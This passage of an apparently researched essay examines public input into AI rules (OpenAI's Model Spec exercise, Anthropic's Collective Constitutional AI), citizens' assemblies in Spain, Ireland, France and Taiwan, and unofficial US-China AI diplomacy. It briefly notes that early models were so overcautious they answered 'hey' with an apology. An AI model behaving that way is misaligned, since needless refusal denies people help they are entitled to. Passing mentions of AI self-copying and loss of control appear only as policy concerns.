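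OpenAI compared these rankings with its rules by having one of its reasoning models rank the same answers using the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that this figure depends on which model does the ranking, and that the model it used had learned from data on human preferences, which may have influenced how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement could therefore come from that training and not from the Model Spec. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

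OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the first, a reasoning model drafted new wording and kept whatever brought the rankings closer to the participants' own. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported the changes. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, such as participants' concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent, but reading every response would be impractical with many more participants. Nobody asked the participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant.

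OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the announcement, lists new wording on political content among the adopted changes. OpenAI did not adopt proposals to allow political content tailored to particular audiences or to allow erotica. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the risk of political targeting as the reason for not adopting the proposal on tailored political content.

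OpenAI's fuller explanation is that participants judged one conversation at a time. A participant might accept one persuasive message for one group of voters without considering the effect of a model writing millions of them. Participants likewise assessed erotica without having to consider children's safety or users' emotional dependence. OpenAI also asked whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended, and whether it could put a rule into practice.

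These are respectable reasons, and they make it harder to assume that public input leads to safer rules. On these two subjects, participants wanted a more permissive model and the company held back. If OpenAI had promised to adopt whatever most people preferred, it would have had to loosen two restrictions that exist partly to prevent harm. But the company chose the prompts and the format, so it was partly responsible for the participants' narrow view, which it later cited as a reason for caution. A longer process could have told participants about the wider risks and asked them again.

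The structure of the Model Spec further limits what the public can change. Its rules form a hierarchy, and those at the top apply regardless of what developers or users ask for. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to higher-level rules. Many of the most important safety rules are at the top, so the public has the least influence over them.

### What reached released models

Public input has changed at least one rule for a released Claude model. For the Claude 3 family, released in March 2024, Anthropic added a principle to encourage respect for disability rights and named its research on Collective Constitutional AI as the source. The evidence is unusually good because, besides this acknowledgment, the public's list of principles mentioned disability and the company's published list of 58 did not. Anthropic might have added something similar later anyway, but the trial seems to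 have been the immediate cause.

Still, this was one principle out of 75, and Anthropic chose it. Few people would object to it, and it required no sacrifice from the company. The principle cannot be traced past January 2026, when Anthropic replaced its list with a long document that explains the company's reasoning to the model.

When Anthropic announced the new constitution, it said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but it did not mention a public process like the one in 2023. Joe Carlsmith (2026), who helped write the document but was speaking personally, told an audience at Yale Law School that a very small number of people write such texts, with input from many others in the company. He wanted more democratic control, but thought elected governments were a much better source of it than "something like a focus group".

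Anthropic has continued to ask people what they want, and its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes a study of 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries. Many of them hoped that AI would give them more time outside work. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page says that the company uses its research findings to change Claude's behaviour and to design new evaluations. But the participants described their hopes and fears without proposing rules or voting on them, and the study came out two months after the constitution.

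OpenAI's 2025 exercise led to changes that the company attributes to public input, but it is less certain how much those changes altered. OpenAI distinguishes changes of principle from clarifications, where participants wanted something that the Model Spec already intended but expressed poorly. A clarification can improve a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the public changed the company's position. In a later account of its approach to the Model Spec, OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

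### Room to experiment, or consultation for show

One explanation for this modest record is that the trials could happen only because their results were not binding. CIP's founders defended them as demonstrations. "We could have spent ten years trying to design a perfect process," Divya Siddarth told Democracy Technologies, adding that the aim was to show what was possible and improve it until such processes became encouraged or mandatory. A company would have been reckless to promise to release a model before seeing the text it would be trained on or testing the training method. Anthropic's first attempts, for example, produced models so overcautious that they answered "hey" with an apology.

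Anthropic may also have been more candid because it had not committed to using the result in a product. It published its mistake with the prompts, its doubts about merging statements and its uncertainty about whether the team could have trained the models without close help from the method's original developers. This explanation for its candor is a guess, since no company has run a binding trial for comparison.

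Critics can answer that the companies gained a reputation for listening and gave up very little for it. Participants in the Anthropic trial learned that their answers would produce rules for training a chatbot, and they did, but the public never got to use that chatbot. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a memo for policymakers, said that the method "increases representation, accountability, and transparency". The trial did make the company's choices more transparent, but it is much harder to see how it made Anthropic more accountable, since the participants could not require the company to do anything. Huang and colleagues themselves wrote that they did not take lightly the risk of invoking democratic legitimacy to justify a model's principles.

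Game theory also gives a reason for scepticism, since a company that meant to ignore the answers would issue the same invitation as one that meant to listen. Outsiders learn more from how a company responds to requests it doesn't want to grant. The known responses so far don't prove good or bad faith, because the concessions, a principle on disability and some revised wording, look easy to make, and the refusals concern requests that carried real risks.

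One of these exercises produced a rule in a released model and another produced changes to a published rulebook, so the charge that they were purely for show goes too far. But neither company has given up any control over its rules. The trials show that about 1,000 people can produce usable principles within weeks, and that a company can train a model on those principles without making it less capable. They offer little evidence that the resulting rules are safer. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias, which is a real benefit, but nobody tested whether it was harder to misuse for serious harm, less deceptive or easier to control.

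A company could commit further without giving the public control over its safety rules. Before asking for input, it could promise to publish every proposal that passes a stated level of support, and to adopt each one or explain in writing why not. OpenAI came close to this in 2025 when it published its data and described what it had declined to adopt. But it had made no such promise beforehand, so it could still decide afterwards which disagreements to answer.

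## Citizens' assemblies and what governments did with their recommendations

Governments have been asking residents for recommendations for much longer than AI companies have, so what happened afterwards is better documented. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017), one of the most careful studies, followed 571 proposals that came out of local participation in Spanish municipalities between 2007 and 2011. By 2014 the councils had carried out 35 per cent of them in full and about 31 per cent in part or in an altered form. They had not acted on about another 31 per cent.

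The proposals came from 39 processes in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid, mostly participatory budgets, strategic plans, advisory councils and one-off workshops. These differ from citizens' assemblies, but as in this study, anyone who follows up an assembly has to decide what counts as carrying out a recommendation.

### What counts as adopted

Font and colleagues gave each proposal a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A proposal scored 1 only if the council had acted on it without significant changes. A proposal that the council had formally accepted but done nothing about scored 0. Everything in between scored 0.5, including a facility built in a different part of town and an activity that residents wanted on weekdays but got at weekends.

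*Tracing the Impact of Proposals from Participatory Processes* (Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith, 2016) counts the hardest cases to classify as partly implemented. Councils had carried out 29 of these proposals for a couple of years and then abandoned them. They had changed another 41 so much that it was debatable whether the result still resembled the original. Moving just the 41 into the rejected group would raise the failure rate from about 31 to about 38 per cent.

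Councils therefore acted on two-thirds of the proposals, but did what residents asked on only about a third. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because much of the information came from local officials and the worst-run processes probably left no documents to find. However, the researchers checked officials' accounts against those of opposition politicians and participants, and left out 40 proposals for which the evidence was too poor.

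A proposal had a 46 per cent chance of full implementation when both the council's governing politicians and the responsible civil servants fully supported it, against 17 per cent otherwise. Cheap proposals were more likely to be implemented than expensive ones, and funding from outside the council also improved a proposal's chances. The town's size and wealth made no detectable difference. Hindsight may exaggerate the effect of official support, since the interviews took place years later and officials may remember having always backed a scheme that went ahead.

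A high rate of adoption can also mean that residents asked for little. Proposals that fitted existing policy had a 42 per cent chance of full implementation, compared with 26 per cent for those that challenged it. On these figures, a process could raise its adoption rate by more than half just by avoiding proposals that would require the council to change its policy. Font and colleagues think that many of the successful proposals would probably have gone ahead even if no resident had suggested them. If so, these proposals count as successes in the tally even though they had no downstream influence.

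Proposals from participatory budgeting were the most likely to be fully implemented, with a 51 per cent chance against 30 per cent for those from other processes. The council usually sets money aside before residents decide how to spend it, and some residents then monitor the work. This suggests that committing money in advance helps, though councils willing to do so may have been more cooperative anyway.

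When councils rejected a proposal or changed it significantly, they usually gave no public explanation. If councils had a duty to respond, residents would at least learn whether their idea had failed because of its cost, a legal obstacle or a politician's dislike.

The OECD reported much higher rates in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020), which covered nearly 300 processes whose members were chosen by lot. It had information on implementation for 55 of them. In about three-quarters of these, the authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations, and in about one in ten they had carried out none. But 55 is less than a fifth of the total, and an authority that has acted on its residents' advice has more reason to publicize it. The measure also counts all recommendations equally, so an authority that carried out 11 small ones and ignored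 nine large ones would be included in the three-quarters.

### Ireland and France

Ireland's best-known assemblies dealt with questions that only voters could settle, because changing the Irish constitution requires a referendum. The Convention on the Constitution, which met from 2012 to 2014, had 66 randomly selected residents, 33 politicians and a chair. The government promised to respond to each recommendation in parliament within four months and to say when it expected to hold a referendum on any constitutional amendment it accepted. It sometimes missed the deadline. In May 2015, 62 per cent of voters approved same-sex marriage, as the Convention had recommended. On the same day, 73 per cent rejected a lower minimum age for presidential candidates, which the Convention had also supported.

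The next body, the Citizens' Assembly, had 99 residents and a judge as its chair. In 2017 it recommended replacing the near-total constitutional ban on abortion, and 64 per cent of its members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee then endorsed much of what the assembly had recommended, and in May 2018, 66 per cent of voters agreed to remove the ban. Polls had shown support for some kind of reform before the assembly met, so a referendum might have happened without it. The assembly's influence is clearer in how far the reform went, since its recommendations were more liberal than many politicians had expected.

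The Irish record also includes failures. The same assembly's recommendations on fixed-term parliaments led to no referendum. In March 2024, voters heavily rejected two amendments, on the family and on care, that followed from a later assembly on gender equality. The government had rewritten the assembly's proposal on care, so nobody knows how voters would have responded to the original.

France's Citizens' Convention for the Climate brought together 150 people chosen by lot, who met from October 2019 to June 2020. They were asked to find socially fair ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030. They produced 149 proposals, which President Emmanuel Macron had promised would go "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulations.

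Macron rejected three of the convention's proposals almost immediately, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends. Ministers changed many of the others while drafting a bill, which parliament then amended. The convention had wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law that passed in August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours. A proposal to add environmental protection to the constitution never went to a referendum because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording.

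Estimates of how much of the convention's work survived depend on whether partly adopted proposals count. The government said that it had taken up most of the proposals in full or in part. The environmental news site Reporterre counted only those kept intact, and in March 2021 it put the figure at about 10 per cent. The government would count the shorter limit for flights, Reporterre would not, and Font and colleagues would probably give it half a point. When the convention's members met in February 2021, they rated the government's treatment of their proposals at an average of 3.3 out of 10.

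The Irish and French recommendations differed in kind, so their outcomes don't simply show that referendums work and presidential promises don't. The Irish successes concerned single yes-or-no questions, and the changes cost the state little money. The French convention produced a long programme that affected airlines, farmers, builders and drivers, all of whom could lobby ministers while the bill was being written. Most AI rules are more like the French programme. Voters could perhaps decide whether to ban a type of system, but they could hardly decide how many days a developer should have to report an incident.

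Macron also promised something he could not deliver alone, since a French president cannot control how parliament votes. A promise to put every proposal before parliament unchanged, with the government's objections attached, would have been easier to keep and to check.

### Public trust when governments ignore the advice

Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere tested whether ignoring an assembly does more harm than never holding one. In an online experiment published in 2023, they gave about 3,100 people in Belgium different accounts of how a political decision was made. Political support was higher when the government had consulted a group of residents and fully adopted its recommendations than when elected politicians had decided without consulting one, but it was lower when the government had consulted a group and not adopted its recommendations.

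The respondents were reading about a decision in a survey, and their reactions may not have lasted. But the result gives governments a practical reason not to convene an assembly on AI unless they are prepared to act on some of its recommendations. It also gives them a reason to ask only questions whose likely answers they already favor, which would protect trust in the short run but make the assembly useless as a source of new policy.

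Participants' trust is a poor predictor of what the wider public will think, especially right after an assembly. During a 2024 assembly on AI in Taiwan, the share of participants who trusted the digital ministry rose by about nine percentage points, before they could know what the ministry would do with their answers.

### Taiwan's assembly and the law on fraud

Supporters of citizens' assemblies most often cite Taiwan's as the AI case that led to a law. Audrey Tang, digital minister at the time, has said that three of the participants' ideas survived a final vote and that more than 85 per cent of the group were happy with the package, concluding, "So, it became law." Tang adds that, according to official sources, investment scams using deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people) fell by more than 94 per cent in 2025. If all of this is right, one afternoon of public discussion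 helped to almost eliminate a serious kind of AI-enabled crime.

*「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, describes an online event held on 23 March 2024. The organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, fewer than one in a hundred. They chose participants to match the population by age, sex and region, and 447 people took part in 44 small groups. Some groups were for people who worked in digital jobs.

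Tang has called the group statistically the same as the wider population. It may have resembled the population on the characteristics the organisers used for selection, but about 88 per cent of participants had a college degree or higher. Nearly 93 per cent needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with about 54 per cent of Taiwan's workforce. People used to technology may be better informed about AI and less likely than others to fall for a fake advertisement.

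The participants answered a questionnaire before and after discussing how large platforms should use AI to protect the reliability of information. The organisers had prepared the policy options, and outside experts had advised on the reading material. The ministry's report gives levels of support for separate proposals and includes no vote on a package of three. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, also lists the four discussion topics, and fraud was not among them.

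The discussion made people slightly less keen on tough rules for platforms.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial fines for platforms that harm information integrity by misusing AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Suspension of AI systems that break the standards, until they are reviewed and corrected | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Labels or watermarks from users on AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% |
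| Public disclosure of the algorithms that platforms use to analyse content and data | 83.1% | 55.6% |

Support for most proposals was so high that it gave legislators little guidance. After the discussion, 85 per cent agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity and 86 per cent agreed that the government should, so most participants must have agreed with both. The large fall in support for publishing algorithms is more informative, because participants had evidently heard an argument against it that they found persuasive.

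The timing also makes it hard to credit the assembly with the law. According to Taiwan's Ministry of Justice, the cabinet drew up a national anti-fraud strategy in July 2022 and expanded it in May 2023. Under the expanded plan, the digital ministry was working on requiring advertising platforms to verify their advertisers' identities. The cabinet approved the draft anti-fraud law on 9 May 2024, about seven weeks after the assembly. Taiwan Today's *EY welcomes LY's passage of fraud-fighting regulations* (2024) reports that the legislature passed it on 12 July. Tang's figure of "two months" between the assembly and the law roughly fits the cabinet's draft.

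Seven weeks is very little time to write a law that covers banks, telephone companies, online shops and games as well as advertising platforms, so the officials drafting it had probably begun before the assembly met. They could still have added or strengthened a clause afterwards, most likely the duty to disclose deepfakes in advertisements, which resembles the labelling proposals that participants supported. But the ministry wrote only that the assembly's results "correspond to" the draft law and that the law met public expectations. It cited no change to the draft that came from the assembly. Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024), an entry in a public database of participation exercises, records only changes in people's knowledge, attitudes and behaviour.

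The law took effect on 31 July 2024, and Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan* notes that the ministry soon designated four foreign advertising platforms that had to comply with it. Platforms that leave up fake celebrity endorsements and similar content face large fines, according to Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation*. Those fines could well explain much of the fall in deepfake scams. The assembly may also have given the government political cover to impose them, an influence that would not be visible in the drafts. Because Taiwan is wary of censorship, evidence that the public wanted platforms to act could have helped the government a good deal.

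In a more direct follow-up to the assembly, the ministry also discussed the participants' concerns with large international technology companies on 17 April 2024. The companies responded positively to the idea of submitting their language models to Taiwan's new AI evaluation centre, though a positive response is not a commitment.

### Newer processes on AI

California opened its Engaged California programme on AI to every resident in May 2026 and published the results in October, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). Participants most strongly supported making AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules on where and how AI can be used safely. One participant wanted models tested for bias before companies release them.

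Open participation lets anyone speak, but those who take part may care about AI much more than their neighbours do. Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam, who studied online participation in the United States and Singapore, warn in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* that it can also produce a lot of activity without changing anything. They argue that online participation platforms need good design and a commitment from the institutions behind them.

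The commitment in California is weak. The governor's office said that the results would "help guide policy decisions" and add to Governor Gavin Newsom's existing AI framework, which includes a transparency law for the most advanced models. That law dates from 2025, so the programme cannot have influenced it. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, less than three months after the report came out, so the recommendations will pass to a successor who did not commission them. An earlier pilot after the Los Angeles fires gathered thousands of residents' views and produced 19 recommendations. Checking how many of these the government has carried out, and how faithfully, would be the best available way to predict what will happen to the recommendations on AI.

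The European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* describes a panel of about 150 people randomly selected from all 27 EU countries. They met three times over three months and gave 23 recommendations to Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen in November 2026. The Commission welcomed the recommendations without saying which it would adopt. AI was one of about a dozen subjects, along with media literacy, social cohesion and crisis preparedness. The panel may have made useful points about AI and elections, but it was not an assembly on AI safety, and its recommendations as a whole are not AI policy.

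The Citizens' Track on AI campaign aims to bring this kind of public deliberation into the UN's talks. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, several universities and groups from Africa, India and Latin America. Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for a public voice in data and AI, is running it for now. The campaign published a white paper around the time of the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, and later that month it published recommendations on how the next Dialogue could include a citizens' track. In September it began designing a toolkit for community assemblies.

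The models for a worldwide process in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) include a network of local dialogues that share a common framework, an online process with carefully recruited participants, and a body that pays existing assemblies to take on AI questions. Such a body might pay a standing climate assembly to consider the environmental effects of AI. This would be cheaper than setting up a new assembly, and a public authority might already be used to responding to the existing one.

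| Process | Who takes part | Mandate | Duty to respond | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's assembly, 2024 | 447 people, recruited by random text message | Advice commissioned by the digital ministry | None stated | A law that fits some of the participants' views, with no proof that they caused it |
| Engaged California, 2026 | Any resident who wishes to | Advice to the state government | None stated; the results will "help guide" policy | A report |
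| European Citizens' Panel, 2026 | About 150 people, selected at random from 27 countries | Advice to the European Commission on democratic resilience | None stated in the Commission's announcement | 23 recommendations on many subjects |
| Citizens' Track on AI | Communities, through assemblies still being designed | None from the UN so far | None | A white paper and recommendations to the UN |

None of the four has anything like the Irish government's promise to answer each recommendation by a deadline. If the European Commission published its decision on each of the 23 recommendations and updated the list every year, outsiders could track what happened to them, as Font and colleagues did in Spain, but without having to conduct 162 interviews.

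### Who should have the last word

Some theorists want assemblies to have much more authority than this. Hélène Landemore has argued for years that people chosen by lot should help govern AI. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made an early case for this, and in 2024 Landemore called for a permanent global citizens' assembly on AI and climate change.

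In September 2026, Landemore and Tang applied the idea to the speed of AI development. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had just said that the race should slow down, but neither company can safely slow down alone, nor can the United States or China. Landemore and Tang see this as a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating, but only if the others cooperate too. They therefore think the players need assurance that the others will cooperate more than they need a world government to coerce them. That requires a way to verify what each company is doing and a witness all sides trust. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators close access to their systems. But if the companies themselves hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds, a rival government has little reason to trust the evaluators' conclusions.

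The proposed independent assembly could plausibly help with the thresholds. Its several hundred members could say how much risk people are willing to accept for faster progress, and evaluators could then measure companies against that standard. It is less clear that the assembly would reassure anyone in Beijing or Washington. A government that fears losing a military advantage wants to know what its rival is building, and the assembly's members couldn't inspect a data centre to find out. It is also uncertain whether the race is a stag hunt. If either government thinks it would gain more by winning than by pausing together, assurance won't be enough.

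The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving assemblies this kind of authority at all. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that citizens govern themselves only if they can come to see the rules they live under as justified. Assemblies are held so that their members can learn and change their minds, but the rest of the public does not go through that process, so by the end the members may no longer think as the public does. If their conclusions then become law, everyone else has to defer to people they did not choose and cannot remove.

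Lafont rejects the common reply that the members are ordinary people, so the rest of us can trust them to decide as we would have. She argues that assemblies are usually divided, and a person outside cannot know whether they would have ended up in the majority or the minority. Their resemblance to the members therefore gives them no reason to accept the majority's view. In Taiwan's vote on disclosing algorithms, for example, many participants changed their minds within hours. A citizen who still favours disclosure might or might not have done the same.

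Landemore argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that a lottery gives everyone an equal chance to serve and that people chosen this way can represent others legitimately, as elected politicians do. This is a fair challenge to parliaments, whose members tend to be richer and better educated than their voters. But once an assembly has disbanded, voters can't remove its members for decisions they dislike, as they can with politicians.

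Lafont's and Landemore's positions are closer in practice than they seem. Lafont thinks assemblies can inform public debate, challenge official policy and draw attention to neglected issues, as long as the wider public keeps the final say. Ireland's referendums met that condition, and voters rejected the proposals put to them in 2024. Landemore also favours combining assemblies with referendums.

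Lafont's objection is hardest to answer at the global level, because there is no world electorate to vote in a referendum. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Landemore proposes a three-stage plan. AI models would first consult a very large number of people and draft principles within months. Next, people from around the world would discuss and correct the draft online. Local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly could then ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

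Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the result would not be enforceable in court, but states that ignored it would damage their reputations. This largely avoids Lafont's objection, since nobody would have to obey the assembly. It also means the plan would do little in the short run to slow a company that wanted to press ahead. Landemore accepts that the Universal Declaration took decades to gain its influence, and she argues for starting with AI models because she fears there may be only a few years.

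The first stage would also depend on companies that the later assembly might want to restrain, because only they have regular contact with so many people. Landemore acknowledges that AI models do not summarise neutrally. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with a survey of people's values in 88 countries and found that the models' answers were often more extreme than the average person's. She would use several models, so that differences between them are recorded, and have people check the result in the later stages. If those stages came late or ran out of money, a draft produced with the companies' own systems might become the one that everybody cites.

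A narrower role might satisfy both sides. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could meet before an emergency and help set limits on what officials may do when there is no time to consult anyone. Another assembly could review afterwards whether the officials had acted legitimately. The first might consider, for instance, when a government may order a company to shut down a model, and for how long. If parliament then debated those limits and put them into law, voters would know whom to hold responsible for them, and officials would not have to guess during a crisis what the public would accept.

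## Unofficial diplomacy and its effect on official talks

Track II diplomacy, which is unofficial, can take place without a government's request, whereas a citizens' assembly usually reports to a government that asked for its advice. Officials can also later deny that they were listening. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part in an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI, regards this as an advantage. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he says that participants explore where the two countries' policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability in the outcomes".

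### How ideas are supposed to reach governments

Track II meetings can give governments deniability without being private. Everyone may know who attended and what they concluded, but no participant can speak for a government. A ministry can therefore let an idea circulate, see how the other country's experts react, and drop it without ever having made or withdrawn an offer.

Track II participants also do work that officials have no time for. Edelman says people in government cannot sit through 100 hours of dialogue or write a 50-page study of every issue, so they rely on outsiders to do it, perhaps more creatively.

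The results of unofficial talks can reach officials in several ways. A participant may take a government job or return to one. Organisers brief ministries before and after meetings. Participants sometimes draft a text together, and each side then gives it to its own officials, who can reuse wording that experts from the other country have already accepted. Herbert Kelman, a Harvard psychologist who ran workshops for Israelis and Palestinians for decades, invited people with political influence but no office, partly because some of them might later take office.

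Researchers call this movement of ideas "transfer." *Assessing Transfer from Track Two Diplomacy* (2009), by the political scientist Esra Çuhadar, compares what unofficial Israeli-Palestinian initiatives on water and on Jerusalem contributed to the official talks. It covers effects on how officials negotiated as well as on what they agreed. Looking only at treaties would miss some of these contributions. The two governments never reached an agreement on Jerusalem, but Israeli academics who had worked on the question in unofficial groups advised their government around the Camp David summit of 2000.

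Participants close to a ministry can get a hearing from officials, but they are not always the best at exploring ideas because they may simply repeat the ministry's positions. Independent participants can think more freely, but officials may not read their report.

Deniability also makes the influence of unofficial talks hard to measure. A government can adopt an idea from them without saying where it came from, so a lack of acknowledgment is weak evidence that the talks had no effect. Participants can also claim credit that nobody can check.

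### Pugwash and Oslo

Supporters of Track II often cite the Pugwash conferences. In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons, and the meetings continued after that. In September 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed using sealed, automatic seismic stations to detect secret underground nuclear tests, which would reduce the need for foreign inspectors. That December, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy offering to accept a few such stations. But the 1963 test ban treaty did not cover underground tests, so it didn't need the stations. The scientists seem to have influenced a negotiating position but not the final treaty.

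There is a stronger case that unofficial talks contributed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. The treaty rested on an argument that was unfamiliar at first, that defences can make an arms race worse because if one side can shoot down missiles, the other will build more of them. American scientists put this argument to Soviet colleagues at a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964 and met resistance. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected it in 1967 when the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, made it in person, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty five years later.

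In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista traced the argument through Soviet scientists with access to their country's leaders. On the American side, Henry Kissinger had attended unofficial meetings with Soviet scientists as a professor, before he became national security adviser and oversaw the negotiations. The evidence for the scientists' influence is therefore an unusual idea, a dated text and a set of people who could have carried the idea to officials. But McNamara had made the same argument officially, missile defences were expensive and unreliable, and American plans to build them gave Moscow a reason to bargain. The scientists probably made the treaty easier to reach, but it might have happened without them.

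The Oslo talks are harder to classify. In January 1993 two Israeli academics, Yair Hirschfeld and Ron Pundak, began meeting PLO officials secretly in Norway while official talks in Washington were stalled. Israel's deputy foreign minister, Yossi Beilin, knew about the meetings and could have disowned them. In May the head of Israel's foreign ministry joined the talks, and in September Israel and the PLO signed a declaration of principles. No other Track II contact has led so clearly to a signed agreement.

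However, the Palestinian participants represented the PLO from the beginning, and by the summer both sides were negotiating officially in secret. The success may therefore be due to a back channel between leaders rather than to free discussion among outsiders. People also disagree about whether the talks succeeded. The declaration postponed the hardest questions, including Jerusalem, refugees and borders, and the peace process collapsed into violence in 2000. The Norwegian historian Hilde Henriksen Waage has argued that Norway, a weak mediator, had to work largely on the terms of the stronger party, Israel. An unofficial channel can thus lead directly to a binding agreement that is a poor bargain for one side.

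### Unofficial talks on AI before the official ones

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing began their dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. John Allen, a retired US general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led it in its early years. In 2020 they published a joint essay calling for cooperation on AI's risks. By 2026 the dialogue had lasted about seven years. Ryan Hass, a former White House adviser on China who takes part, describes its progress as "very jagged", with sudden advances after meetings that seem to achieve nothing.

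The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists instead of security experts. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and other prominent researchers from China and the West first met in Britain in October 2023. They called on AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines, including a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval. Guest and Williams note that some people from Chinese companies signed the Beijing statement. In Venice that September the scientists proposed that countries set up authorities to detect and respond to AI incidents, with an international body to connect them.

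These were two of many such efforts. Kimmel, a former US diplomat who has studied the talks for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, counts 12 Track II dialogues between China and the West. Not all of them are between China and the United States, and the count does not show whether anyone in government used the results.

### Geneva and Lima

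Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI. The only meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and produced no joint statement, project or rule. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the American side raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese side objected to US export controls on AI chips.

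Official descriptions of diplomatic talks are evidently poor evidence of how candid the talks were. Afterwards the United States described these talks as "candid and constructive", and China called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Hass has since called the same meeting "shambolic" and said the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda.

A common explanation is that the governments sent different kinds of people. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) describe the delegations similarly but say the meeting was about military uses of AI.

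Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the collapse of the US-China channel mainly to its reliance on general diplomatic and security staff, and says the Geneva talks sorely lacked technical expertise. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the US delegation. Both handled technology policy, so they might seem like technical experts compared with China's diplomats, though not compared with people who test AI models professionally. The foreign ministry department responsible for North America led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI's risks.

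The Geneva meeting is an awkward case for supporters of Track II, because pre-negotiation is supposed to settle what a meeting is about, yet the officials arrived expecting to discuss different things. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had been running for more than four years by then. Less than two weeks before the meeting, Guest and Williams could cite three published sets of suggestions for official talks, two of them co-written by Hass.

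Six months later, in November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said neither country was about to hand that decision to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). He called human control a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side's policy depended on the other's; the governments had negotiated only when and how to announce the principle.

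The official Geneva talks did not continue after the US administration changed in January 2025. Unofficial meetings did, and one produced a detailed text that October. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) records four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing among former officials, academics and people from industry. The participants urged both governments to begin bilateral talks on AI safety, focused on testing methods that work in both countries. They also wanted a high-level dialogue about losing control of AI systems, run by leading laboratories and safety experts, and an agreement that neither country would launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres.

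### The official dialogue of 2026

Official interest revived in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release it publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point in the effort to restart bilateral talks. When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to a dialogue between their governments, which China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors.

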